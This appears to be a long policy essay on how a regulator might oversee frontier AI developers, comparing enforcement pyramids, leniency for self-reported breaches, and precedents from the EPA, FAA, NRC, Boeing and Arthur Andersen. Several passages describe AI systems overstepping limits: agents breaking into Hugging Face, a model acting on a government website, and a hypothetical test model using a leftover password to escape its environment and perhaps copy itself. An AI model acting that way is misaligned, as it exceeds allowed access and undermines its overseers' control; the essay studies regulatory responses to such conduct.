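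Anderljung and colleagues think requiring a licence only for release may be too late. A thief could steal a model before release, and developers use new models internally and let paid testers try them long before the public sees them. So they also discuss a licence for development, which could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. American law already requires approval in advance for testing experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate, and for handling the most dangerous germs and toxins.

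"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) considers licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate, and it cautions that licensing could be excessive for the models of the time. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, which is relevant to the condition about harm, though a break-in is well short of large-scale harm. The paper also warns that early rules could lock in poor standards, that licensing could entrench the biggest companies, and that a regulator without enough expertise is easier to capture. Capture is a serious risk for a licensing agency, because its approval would be worth billions to a developer and each decision would rest on evidence the developer supplied.

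### Replies from the pyramid's defenders

Braithwaite treats starting at the base of the pyramid as a presumption that an agency can override, so the agency need not try persuasion first in an emergency. Baldwin and Black report that he later adapted the scheme to different kinds of firm. Negotiation remains the starting point, but the agency should deter firms that calculate whether to comply and incapacitate those that are incompetent or irrational, such as by revoking their licences. A developer that means well but cannot contain its own model is arguably incompetent in this sense, and Braithwaite's scheme would let the agency stop it without finding that it acted in bad faith.

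This reply saves the pyramid from absurd results, but an agency still faces the hard question of which events justify overriding the presumption. An official who wants good relations with a developer can always find that a particular event does not. Fixed rules answer the question in advance, though sometimes badly.

Defenders can also point out that licensing fits within the pyramid, whose top two steps are suspending and revoking a licence. An AI agency can't use those sanctions if companies don't need a licence, so a licensing law would give it the top sanction that it otherwise lacks. The agency could check the most dangerous activities in advance and use persuasion for everything else, much as an aviation authority can require a certificate but respond to a late form with a reminder.

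Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, accepts that the sanctions at the pyramid's peak are expensive and require a capable state. Licensing requires at least as much, because the agency must also judge the models of well-behaved developers. An agency without the staff to do that will approve whatever it receives, and developers will be able to cite the approval when something goes wrong.

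### Two reports in one week

Suppose that on Monday an agency receives an incident report, three weeks late, about a fault the developer has already fixed. On Thursday an engineer at the same company tells the agency that a model under test has used a leftover password to reach computers outside its test environment. The company is still finding out what the model did there and whether it left anything running.

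| Position | The late report | The model outside its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion first | Telephone, and help the developer fix its procedure. | Ask the developer to stop the model at once, and order it to if it hesitates. |
| Guarding against capture | Do the same, but record the reasons for not fining it. | Order a halt, and send investigators who have never dealt with the developer. |
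| Tripartism | Show the file to the public-interest group. | Order a halt, and let the group challenge any decision to lift it. |
| Several measures at once | Telephone. | Order a halt, warn the owners of the other computers and bring in outside investigators the same day. |
| Fixed rules | Impose the standard penalty for lateness. | Suspend the model automatically until it passes set tests. |
| Prior approval | Note it for the next licence decision. | Suspend the development licence until the developer shows that it can contain the model. |

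Most approaches would allow the regulator to start with persuasion in Monday's case, because the harm is small and the regulator can respond further when the developer files again next quarter. Only fixed rules would require a penalty, since exceptions for friendly firms would defeat the rules' purpose.

Advocates of each approach agree that a model that has taken stray actions should be stopped, but they disagree over whether the agency should ask the developer to stop it before ordering it to. Asking might delay the shutdown by an hour. That delay is acceptable if the model has only filled in a few online forms, as Anthropic's did on the State Department website, but dangerous if it is copying itself to other machines. The agency doesn't know which is happening, and only the developer's employees have any information about it, which favours an immediate order. However, a rule that triggered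 such orders automatically would also halt a model that had only filled in forms, and a developer that expected a suspension for every stray action might stop looking for such actions.

Under Baldwin and Black's approach, the agency would also consider whether the two events have a common cause, a question the other approaches leave out. A company that files late may have poor records of what its models do, in which case its assurance on Thursday that everything is under control deserves less trust. On this view, Monday's report does not call for a harsher penalty, but it gives the agency less reason to wait.

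Yeung's objection is also weaker if the agency separates the halt from the punishment. It can order the halt because of the danger, whatever the developer's attitude, and decide on sanctions later, when it knows whether the company hid anything. The engineers can then cooperate without admitting guilt, which should also reduce the resentment that Parker describes. But the agency must already have the legal power to order the halt, because if it can only impose fines, it will have to ask the developer to stop.

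## Whether leniency brings more honest reports

Once an agency has halted a dangerous model, it still has to decide how heavily to penalise the developer for the breach, and whether to reduce the penalty if the developer reported the breach itself. Supporters of persuasion favour leniency because tit for tat works only if candour is rewarded. Critics who fear capture reply that a sympathetic official could use leniency to do the developer a favour. Those worried about catastrophic harm doubt that a company should get a lower penalty for reporting a breach it had a duty to prevent.

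Leniency could affect how many reports the agency receives, how truthful they are, and how safely developers behave. These effects do not always occur together. If companies admit to late paperwork but do not report dangerous faults, the agency receives more reports but learns little that it needs to know.

### What a confession should cost

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) made the economic argument for leniency in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Inspections cost money, so an agency checks only some firms and heavily fines those it catches. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm that has broken a rule can confess and pay a smaller fine for certain. If the smaller fine equals the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, the firm expects to pay the same whether or not it confesses, so breaking the rule is no more attractive than before.

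Suppose 100 of 1,000 factories break a rule. The agency inspects one factory in five, which costs it $5,000 per visit, and fines the offenders it finds $50,000. An offender that stays silent therefore pays $10,000 on average, and the agency offers to fine any factory that confesses that amount instead.

| | No reward for confessing | Lower fine for confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a breach to the factory | 20% chance of $50,000 | $10,000 for certain |
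| Factories the agency may need to inspect | 1,000 | 900 |
| Inspections (one in five) | 200 | 180 |
| Cost of inspections | $1 million | $900,000 |
| Fines collected | $1 million | $1 million |

Deterrence is the same in both columns. In each, a factory that would gain $12,000 from the breach goes ahead, and one that would gain $8,000 does not.

The discount matches the factory's chance of escape, so an agency that detects few breaches has to offer a large one. If it caught only one offender in twenty, it would have to charge a confessing factory $2,500 instead of $50,000. This would not weaken deterrence any more than the low detection rate already does, though it would look scandalous, because offenders who stayed silent would also pay $2,500 on average. A full amnesty would weaken deterrence further, because any factory with something to gain could break the rule, confess and keep the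 gain.

The argument also holds when inspectors make mistakes. If they overlook a quarter of the breaches at the factories they visit, the penalty for confessing has to fall to $7,500. Kaplow and Shavell show that errors make self-reporting more valuable, since the agency has to inspect more often to deter breaches and each confession saves it more work. In their model, every guilty firm confesses, so any firm that an inspector later "catches" is innocent. Real agencies are not in that position, but one with unreliable tests of AI models should hesitate before it treats a disputed result as proof of a lie.

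With only a handful of developers, the agency saves almost nothing. The agency in the example avoids 20 inspections because 100 factories confess. If one developer out of seven confesses, the agency avoids a fifth of an inspection on average, and it must spend staff time on a case it probably wouldn't otherwise have had to handle. With a one-in-five chance of inspection, the agency saves money under Kaplow and Shavell's formula only if handling a confession costs less than a quarter as much as an inspection.

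A stronger reason for leniency towards AI developers is that early reports may help to limit the damage, a point Kaplow and Shavell make only in a footnote, about toxic spills. An agency that learns within hours that a model is loose on other companies' computers can warn those companies. This benefit does not depend on the number of firms.

The value of a discount for self-reporting also depends on the method of enforcement. When the authorities know that something has happened but not who did it, a confession ends the search. The discount should then be large if investigators have little evidence and small if they have a lot. An agency is in this position when a company finds an unknown AI agent in its systems. By contrast, a police officer posted at the roadside costs the same whether or not some drivers confess to speeding. An evaluator working inside a developer's offices is similar,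 so a discount for self-reports would not save the agency much there.

### Reporting a smaller breach

A developer can also file a false report that describes a serious incident as a minor one. In Kaplow and Shavell's fuller model, which covers several kinds of breach, the amount a firm saves by reporting the wrong kind must not exceed the penalty it expects for lying.

Suppose that the highest fine is $3 million, and that a developer pays $600,000 if it reports a serious incident and $150,000 if it reports a minor one. A developer that reports a serious incident as minor saves $450,000, but must pay another $2.85 million if the agency finds out. To deter this, the agency must check at least 16 percent of reports of minor incidents (450,000/2,850,000). It must also check at least 20 percent of developers that report nothing (600,000/3,000,000). Trusting a developer because it files many reports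 of minor incidents would be a mistake, since those reports need nearly as much checking as silence does.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why firms often fail to report. The discount may be too small, which they think is common. A firm may underestimate the risk of being caught, or not know that it has broken a rule. Other firms know that they are unusually hard to catch. A developer that has lost the logs of an incident may put its risk of being caught at 5 percent when the agency's average is 20 percent. Its expected fine for staying silent is then $150,000, well below the $600,000 fine for reporting. The agency would hear about incidents that were likely to come out anyway and miss the best-hidden ones.

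Publicity can cost a developer more than the fine. If news of an incident would cost it $20 million in lost business, reporting costs $20 million even if the agency waives the fine. With a one-in-five chance of discovery and a $3 million fine, the expected cost of silence is 0.2 × ($20 million + $3 million), or $4.6 million. The fine for concealment would have to exceed $80 million, far above New York's maximum, for reporting to cost less. An agency could remove the cost of publicity by keeping reports confidential, but that would make it harder for outsiders to see whether officials acted on them.

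### Tests of responsive enforcement

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, each firm deals with the agency only once, so their argument supports a discount for self-reporting but doesn't show that cooperative relations help. Scholz (1991), in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, looked for evidence that they do by comparing workplace safety enforcement by OSHA and its state counterparts across American states. He found that cooperation made enforcement more effective, as measured by injury rates. But the people the law was meant to protect tended to oppose and undermine the cooperative approach. Scholz argued that this was because politicians and unions find it harder to control inspectors who have the discretion to cooperate.

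In *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Scholz and Gray found that penalties also reduced injuries at manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. They predicted that a 10 percent increase in inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2 percent. Inspecting a plant affected its later accidents, as did the general likelihood of inspection at similar plants. The pattern was more consistent with firms paying attention to safety after something alarms them than with firms constantly calculating expected fines. Penalties may therefore work partly by drawing managers' attention to a problem.

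An inspection might do this without any penalty. *Can government facilitate cooperation?* sets out a model of OSHA enforcement in which a visit prompted by a worker's complaint can reduce injuries because it shows managers that their staff distrust them. An AI agency that acted on an engineer's complaint could send a similar signal. In all these injury results, however, some of the fall in accidents may be a fall in recording them, because American employers keep the injury records themselves.

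*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009), the most direct test of tit for tat, found little of it at the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The study drew on a survey that 999 large Australian businesses answered in 2004 and 2005, using firms' accounts of how the agency had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation. It distinguished tit for tat from the version of responsive regulation that Braithwaite calls restorative justice, an approach that tries to repair the harm and win the offender over.

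Tit for tat seldom occurred. Where it did, Nielsen and Parker found a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes. Restorative treatment was more clearly linked to better attitudes, but not to better behaviour. This casts doubt on whether an agency can improve both with one approach. But a body that polices a whole economy will rarely deal with the same firm often enough to play tit for tat.

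A second analysis of the survey, *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011), was more encouraging. It sorted the businesses by whether they saw the ACCC as threatening, unthreatening, or both strong and fair. Fear of the agency had some effect on how firms managed compliance. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair had better compliance systems and attitudes, but they were a minority. A firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. The data were self-reported, and having a good compliance department may lead a company to think better of the regulator.

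The article is named after Allan Fels, who led the ACCC until 2003 and often used the media to shame offenders. In interviews before the survey, one lawyer complained that the agency took companies to court over minor breaches to send a message to others, when it might have shown some leniency to those with compliance systems. Fels argued that publicity protected the agency from lobbying behind closed doors. An AI agency would face the same choice with each incident report, because publicising it would build public support but make the next developer less willing to file one.

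### Inspectors who disagreed

In *Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo* ("That's just how fish smells"), Mascini and van Wijk (2008) studied the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority, which had officially adopted responsive regulation. Its motto was "hard where necessary and soft where possible". Van Wijk accompanied 17 inspectors to 106 restaurants, shops and other food businesses. He asked the inspectors beforehand how they meant to behave and afterwards whether things had gone as expected.

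Eight of the inspectors thought that bad businesses outnumbered good ones, four thought the opposite and three saw a balance. In a training exercise, 23 inspectors chose 11 different responses to the same invented case. One would have given the owner only two warnings, while another would have imposed more than €2,000 in fines. One team issued a fine in 86 percent of the exercise cases, and the other in 26 percent.

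The difference also showed in their work. At a summer festival, the stricter team wrote fine after fine at its end of the site while the other gave advice. The teams disagreed over whether a Peking duck hanging unrefrigerated was a hazard. When an inspector walked into one Chinese restaurant, the owner asked which team he belonged to.

This kind of disagreement would undermine any discount for self-reporting. Suppose some officials waive the fine for a developer that confesses, while others impose it in full. If the chance of detection is one in five, confessing is worthwhile only if fewer than one in five officials would impose the fine. A single agency dealing with seven developers could avoid the problem by having the same few people decide every case. But the restaurant owner could see that one team was harsher only by comparing it with another, and nobody could make that comparison if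 every developer faced the same officials.

Inspectors could not always respond as they wanted to. Some imposed fines that they expected to backfire because they felt the rules required it. Others held back because they thought the agency's penalties office would reject the case. Advice failed when the owner did not understand it. One supermarket owner nodded throughout an inspector's explanation, but van Wijk learned the next day that the owner spoke no Dutch and had changed nothing.

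Friendly inspections also went wrong because owners focused on the one bad moment. A visit to a snack bar was almost cosy until the inspector fined the owner for exceeding a temperature limit, and the owner then launched into a tirade about the agency and the rule of law. At a restaurant, an inspector chatted amiably throughout his visit and then remarked that the owner's cold store smelled. Mascini and van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, conclude that businesses tend to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intend.

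The study did not measure whether food became safer, and it covered only part of one agency. Its finding about resentment still matters for tit for tat, which assumes that each side understands the other's moves. If a company takes a warning for an attack and the agency takes the company's anger for defiance, each may go on punishing the other. Mascini and van Wijk suggest that an inspector might sometimes do better not to return hostility, though an unwilling firm could exploit this. Frontier developers have lawyers who will understand what an agency's letter means, but who may also look for hostile intent in it because that is part of their job.

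Some industries might respond better than others. Gezelius argues that the success of tit for tat depends on moral support for the law, and that people obey partly because they fear their peers will condemn them. He did not test this hypothesis, but it suggests that an AI regulator would gain more from punishing a hidden incident, which safety researchers at rival companies would also condemn, than from punishing a form filed late.

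Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, judges that gradual escalation has proved "challenging in many respects" for agencies. He thinks the pyramid became popular partly because it endorsed the professional freedom that inspectors wanted. Its wide use is therefore poor evidence that it works.

That freedom can still be valuable. In the second Gujarat experiment, described earlier, doubling inspections had little effect on pollution. Duflo and colleagues argued in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that the extra inspections did little because the researchers had assigned them at random. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the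 same number of random ones. With seven developers, officials can visit them all, but they still have to choose which models, logs and teams to examine, and their judgement could matter as much there.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's bargain

The United States has run the largest experiment with leniency for self-reports in environmental law. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* traces it to 1986, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) encouraged companies to audit themselves but offered them nothing in return for reporting what they found. After several prominent cases in which regulators severely penalised companies that had uncovered their own violations, the EPA introduced its Audit Policy in 1995.

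As revised in 2000, the EPA's policy waives the punitive part of the fine if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, and three-quarters of that part if the company finds it some other way. The company must normally report the violation within 21 days, correct it and prevent it from recurring. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, which a full amnesty would let it keep. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

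The threat of enforcement seems to have prompted many of the disclosures. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, who compiled data on the policy, found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently faced enforcement measures. Immunity from prosecution also made disclosure more likely. The effect of enforcement fits Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning that a reduced penalty is worth something only to a firm that fears detection.

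The EPA received more reports, but the violations that companies disclosed were typically minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared them with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were relatively minor, and were more likely to concern a failure to file reports than actual emissions. Companies may have been hiding serious violations, or those that audit themselves may commit fewer.

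The evidence on conduct is better. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later had better compliance and environmental records. Regulators also inspected them less, which the results suggest was justified. But companies chose whether to disclose, so the ones that did may already have been improving.

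Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined which companies kept that promise, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through. Close monitoring with few explicit threats resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite meant by a benign big gun. The result about poor records is a warning, because the agency would most like to rely on the promise of a developer with a history of hiding incidents.

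### What pilots tell NASA

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same high ground. The second airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon handed the reports over to the space agency NASA, which removes names before it shares anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days avoids a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it from another source. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate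 violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

The programme has brought in a very large number of reports, but NASA cautions that they can't be used to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The programme also doesn't show that waiving punishment is safe in every field. Pilots have a strong reason to avoid mistakes whatever the FAA does, because they are on the aircraft. A software engineer who misconfigures a test does not share the danger in this way, and neither does the company.

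A later programme came closer to tripartism. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report safety problems, and a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union tries to agree on a response. A 2009 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program*, found that it was used inconsistently and could be abused, partly because the FAA had not made clear that the programme was not an amnesty. The audit also found that the FAA could not properly analyse the reports nationally.

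Airlines can report their own violations under a separate programme. Southwest Airlines used it in 2007 while it kept flying aircraft that had missed inspections. In 2014 the inspector general found that the FAA did not do enough to check that airlines had identified and fixed the root causes of the violations they disclosed.

In 2015 the FAA extended leniency to its ordinary enforcement. Inspectors were to respond to most unintentional violations with advice, training or better procedures, and reserve legal action for deliberate or reckless conduct and for violators unwilling to fix the problem. *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy was improving safety and had not put any single office in charge of overseeing it.

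### From thousands of firms to seven

The people who run aviation's reporting programmes learn mainly by comparing many reports of small mistakes. Seven AI developers will produce fewer incidents, and a larger share will be unprecedented, so an agency would have to study each one in detail. It would be easier to copy aviation's protection for individuals and its separation between the body that receives reports and the body that punishes. However, AI engineers have no licence that a regulator could revoke, so they need protection mainly from their employers.

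The EPA's experience partly applies to AI developers. The companies that disclosed violations to the EPA felt watched, and an agency could watch seven developers more closely than the EPA could watch American industry. But researchers could not reproduce the EPA's statistical evidence, because seven developers are too few to separate the effect of leniency from their other differences. The bias towards minor disclosures would probably persist, since developers have the same reason as chemical companies to disclose paperwork violations first.

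With so few cases, the agency could set a discount for each one. Following Kaplow and Shavell's advice on confessions, it could reduce the discount as the chance of discovery rises. If the full fine is $3 million and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding an incident, a developer that reports it at once would pay $300,000. If the developer reports only after a victim has noticed the intrusion, when the chance is 70 percent, it would pay $2.1 million. This rewards prompt reporting, which matters most when a model may still be running somewhere. But every developer would learn what the others paid, and the agency would have to explain the difference.

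A new AI agency would also have to decide how strictly to begin. Regulatory Frontlines describes local officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu who enforced new energy efficiency rules formally and coercively at first, then relaxed once they knew the firms. This approach made clear that the rules were in force and reduced uncertainty about how to comply. The agency might do the same with reporting deadlines, which are easy to understand and meet.

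To find out whether reporting had become more honest as well as more frequent, the agency could compare developers' reports with incidents it learned of from other sources. Suppose that in one year developers report 40 incidents, and that hacked companies and outside evaluators independently report 12. If nine of the 12 are also among the 40, developers are reporting about three-quarters of their incidents, which suggests a true total of about 53. Outsiders also found nine of the 40 incidents that developers reported, or 22.5 percent, which gives an estimate of the chance of discovery. The agency needs that estimate in order to set its discount.

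Both estimates are likely to be too high. Outsiders mostly find incidents that spread beyond a developer's own computers, and the developer has the most reason to report those same incidents because it expects them to become public. Incidents that stay on the developer's computers are less likely to appear on either list, and only someone with access to those computers could count them.

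## Whether an agency can punish one of only a few firms

A reduced penalty gives a developer a reason to confess to a breach only if the developer believes the agency would otherwise impose the full penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite's "benign big gun" and Harrington's watch list depend on the same belief. An agency that oversees seven developers may struggle to persuade any of them that it would ever use its top sanction.

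When a city closes one of its 2,000 restaurants, the customers eat somewhere else that evening. If an agency took a frontier developer's models off the market, hospitals, banks, software companies and government departments would have to rebuild their software on a rival's model, and the rivals might lack the computing power to serve everyone at once. The government may also count on the developer for military work, tax revenue or a lead over other countries. The company knows that closing it would hurt people the agency exists to protect.

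A threat deters a firm in proportion to the sanction's cost multiplied by the chance that the agency would use it. The table uses invented numbers to show how a developer caught lying might view three sanctions.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Chance that the agency would use it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $3 million | 95% | $2.85 million |
| No new models for three months | $2 billion | 40% | $800 million |
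| Removal from the market | $50 billion | 1% | $500 million |

Removal would cost the developer 25 times as much as the three-month ban, but it deters less because the developer thinks the agency is 40 times less likely to impose it.

An agency's threats can also be more believable when it regulates few firms, because news of a sanction reaches all of them. Suppose developers think the agency is equally likely to be strict, suspending every developer it proves has lied, or timid, suspending one in ten. They would then estimate a 55 percent chance of suspension for a proven lie. If the agency suspends the first developer it catches, they should raise that estimate to about 92 percent. If it doesn't, they should lower it to 10 percent. An AI agency's first serious case would therefore greatly affect its reputation.

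### The NRC's action matrix

The United States has just over 90 working nuclear reactors. Closing one removes enough electricity for several hundred thousand homes, and its owner must buy replacement power. Since 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has used a table called the action matrix to decide how to respond when a plant performs badly. The NRC grades inspectors' findings and each plant's performance figures by colour, from green (least serious) through white and yellow to red. In the NRC's May 2026 manual, the matrix has five columns for operating plants.

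| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green results, or white findings that the company identified itself | Routine inspections. The company fixes its own problems. |
| 2. Regulatory response | Other white results | The company analyses the cause, and an extra inspection checks the analysis. A mid-level official discusses it with the company, perhaps by telephone. |
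| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result | The company must also ask whether its safety culture contributed. Inspectors judge for themselves how far the problem extends, and the head of the NRC's regional office normally meets the company in public. |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone (an area of safety) | Several yellow results or one red | Outsiders assess the company's safety culture, and its leaders normally meet the commissioners within six months. After a much larger inspection, a formal letter lists what the company must do. The NRC may order a shutdown. |
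| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the company can or will run the plant safely | The NRC orders a shutdown. |

A further column covers plants in a long shutdown with performance problems, which the NRC handles through a separate procedure.

None of the matrix's columns prescribes a fine, because the NRC has a separate process for penalising violations, including deliberate ones. Under the matrix, a company that does badly mainly loses time and is embarrassed, as more inspectors arrive and more senior officials question it in public. A plant in the fourth column stays there until it has done what the letter requires, even if the NRC has closed every original finding. The NRC can then watch it more closely for up to two more years.

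The matrix also gives companies a reason to look for their own faults, since a white finding that a company identifies itself leaves the plant in the first column. The grades trigger the response directly (NRC 2017), so an official who likes a company can't simply decide to wait. The NRC can depart from the matrix, but it publishes the departures and presents its evaluation of them to the commissioners. It lists 23 since 2000, including one in February 2015 that put the Monticello plant in the second column instead of the fourth.

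The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an American campaign group, describes how this worked at a plant in Arizona. The owner dismissed the early findings as isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. The NRC's additional inspections found more problems, and the plant fell as far as the fourth column. By then the owner had replaced the plant's senior managers. This is only one case, but a small fine would probably not have led the owner to replace them.

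### False statements at Davis-Besse

The action matrix depends on the information that reaches the NRC. Engineers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had known since 1996 that boric acid from the cooling water was collecting on the lid of the reactor vessel. In August 2001, after other plants found cracks in the nozzles that pass through their lids, the NRC told operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop in late March 2002. A January shutdown would have lasted longer and cost more, mainly in replacement electricity.

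FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters arguing that the plant was safe. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) with the company sets out the false statements in them. In one letter, the company claimed that engineers had inspected the entire lid in 1996. The engineer who did that inspection had filmed it, and the film showed that the access ports made a full inspection impossible, but the engineer still reviewed and approved the letter. In another letter, the company used the same claim to calculate that the risk of damage to the reactor core was acceptably low.

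NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed with FirstEnergy on a shutdown in mid-February. Soon afterwards, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had eaten through six inches of steel and reached a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was bulging slightly and showed signs of cracking.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC had no guidance on when to close a plant, so the agency used its guidance on licence changes. The NRC underestimated the risk, but even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. It also considered FirstEnergy a good performer and therefore inspected the plant less. All of the plant's grades were green in the quarter when the hole was discovered, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. The NRC's own inspector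 general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to the owner. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that conclusion, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

The NRC (2006) later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, and took action against five people. The company also paid $28 million to settle the criminal case through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge as long as the company keeps certain promises. It could not deduct the $28 million from its taxes or pass the cost on to customers through their electricity rates. Prosecutors said the penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained from the delay (Justice Department, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). They also charged two former employees and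 a contractor, one of whom was sentenced to four months of home confinement (Justice Department, *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*, 2008).

The shutdown cost about $600 million in repairs and replacement power by press estimates, far more than both penalties. The NRC placed the plant under its highest level of staff oversight in May 2002 and did not allow a restart until March 2004, after extensive repairs and major management changes (NRC, 2004). Because the plant had already stopped for refuelling, the NRC only had to refuse a restart, which took less resolve than ordering a working plant to close. An AI agency would similarly find it easier to withhold approval from a new model than to withdraw one that millions of people already use.

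According to Power Magazine, Ohio's government later approved a $1.3 billion bailout to keep Davis-Besse and another plant open, and in 2021 FirstEnergy's parent company admitted conspiring to pay millions of dollars to a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives in return for it. Prosecutors deferred that charge as well.

### The industry's own inspectors

The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also inspects the plants, though it needed the NRC's help with its most stubborn members. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* explains that competitors paid to have their plants criticised because a serious accident at one could turn the public against all of them, so each company had a stake in how the others behaved. INPO's inspectors were mostly people who had run reactors. They gave each plant a confidential grade, and INPO's president compared the grades in front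 of the companies' chief executives.

This peer pressure worked on most companies but failed at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local watchdog group. The company did little in response. On 31 March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down and called its continued operation an immediate threat to public health and safety. The NRC later proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 of the 36 licensed operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

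INPO then told the company's board that senior management was at fault, and within about a year of the shutdown the chief executive and president had left. Rees concludes that INPO could rely on persuasion because the NRC stood behind it. INPO had known about Peach Bottom's decline for more than two years, but it could not close the plant. A similar body for frontier AI might hear about incidents early from engineers who trust it, but it would need an agreed threshold for reporting them to the agency.

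### Boeing and the production cap

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets, and an airline that wants to switch may wait years for delivery. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a new flight-control system pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the FAA about the system, so pilots' manuals and training left it out.

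The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off, but nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing.

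The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud. A judge rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because of its process for choosing an outside monitor. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion. The judge dismissed the case that November, though he disagreed that this served the public interest. A conviction could have put Boeing's government contracts at risk, and the United States buys many of its military aircraft from Boeing. A developer watching this case would conclude that a large supplier can break one settlement and get another.

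The FAA used a sanction between a fine and a closure. In January 2024 it limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month, although Boeing had planned to reach about 50. The FAA tied any increase to measures of quality, such as how much work the factory had to redo, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. While airlines kept the aircraft they had and Boeing kept its workers, Boeing could not increase production beyond the limit until it satisfied the FAA. By comparison, the fine the FAA proposed in September 2025 for safety violations around the time of the blowout was $3.1 million, less than the price of one aircraft.

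The cap's effect on quality is uncertain. Boeing's output stayed below 38 a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike, so the cap often did not restrict production. Airlines also bore some of the burden, since they received new aircraft later.

The FAA also took back work it had delegated to Boeing, whose own staff used to issue the certificate that each new aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA took over this task for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and began to return part of it in September 2025. Frontier developers similarly test their own models, and an agency could take over testing from a developer that had misreported its results.

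### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

In 2001 five accounting firms audited most of the world's large companies. One of them, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's staff destroyed documents as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to look into Enron's accounts. Prosecutors indicted the whole firm in March 2002. Clients left before the trial, because few companies wanted accounts signed by an auditor that might soon lose its licence. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and the firm stopped auditing public companies in August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

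The court fined Andersen only $500,000, but the indictment had destroyed the firm before prosecutors had proved anything. When the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, almost nothing was left of the firm. The SEC had fined Andersen $7 million in 2001 over another client's false accounts. The authorities had used few penalties between a fine the firm could easily pay and a charge it could not survive, which is close to what Scott calls a broken pyramid.

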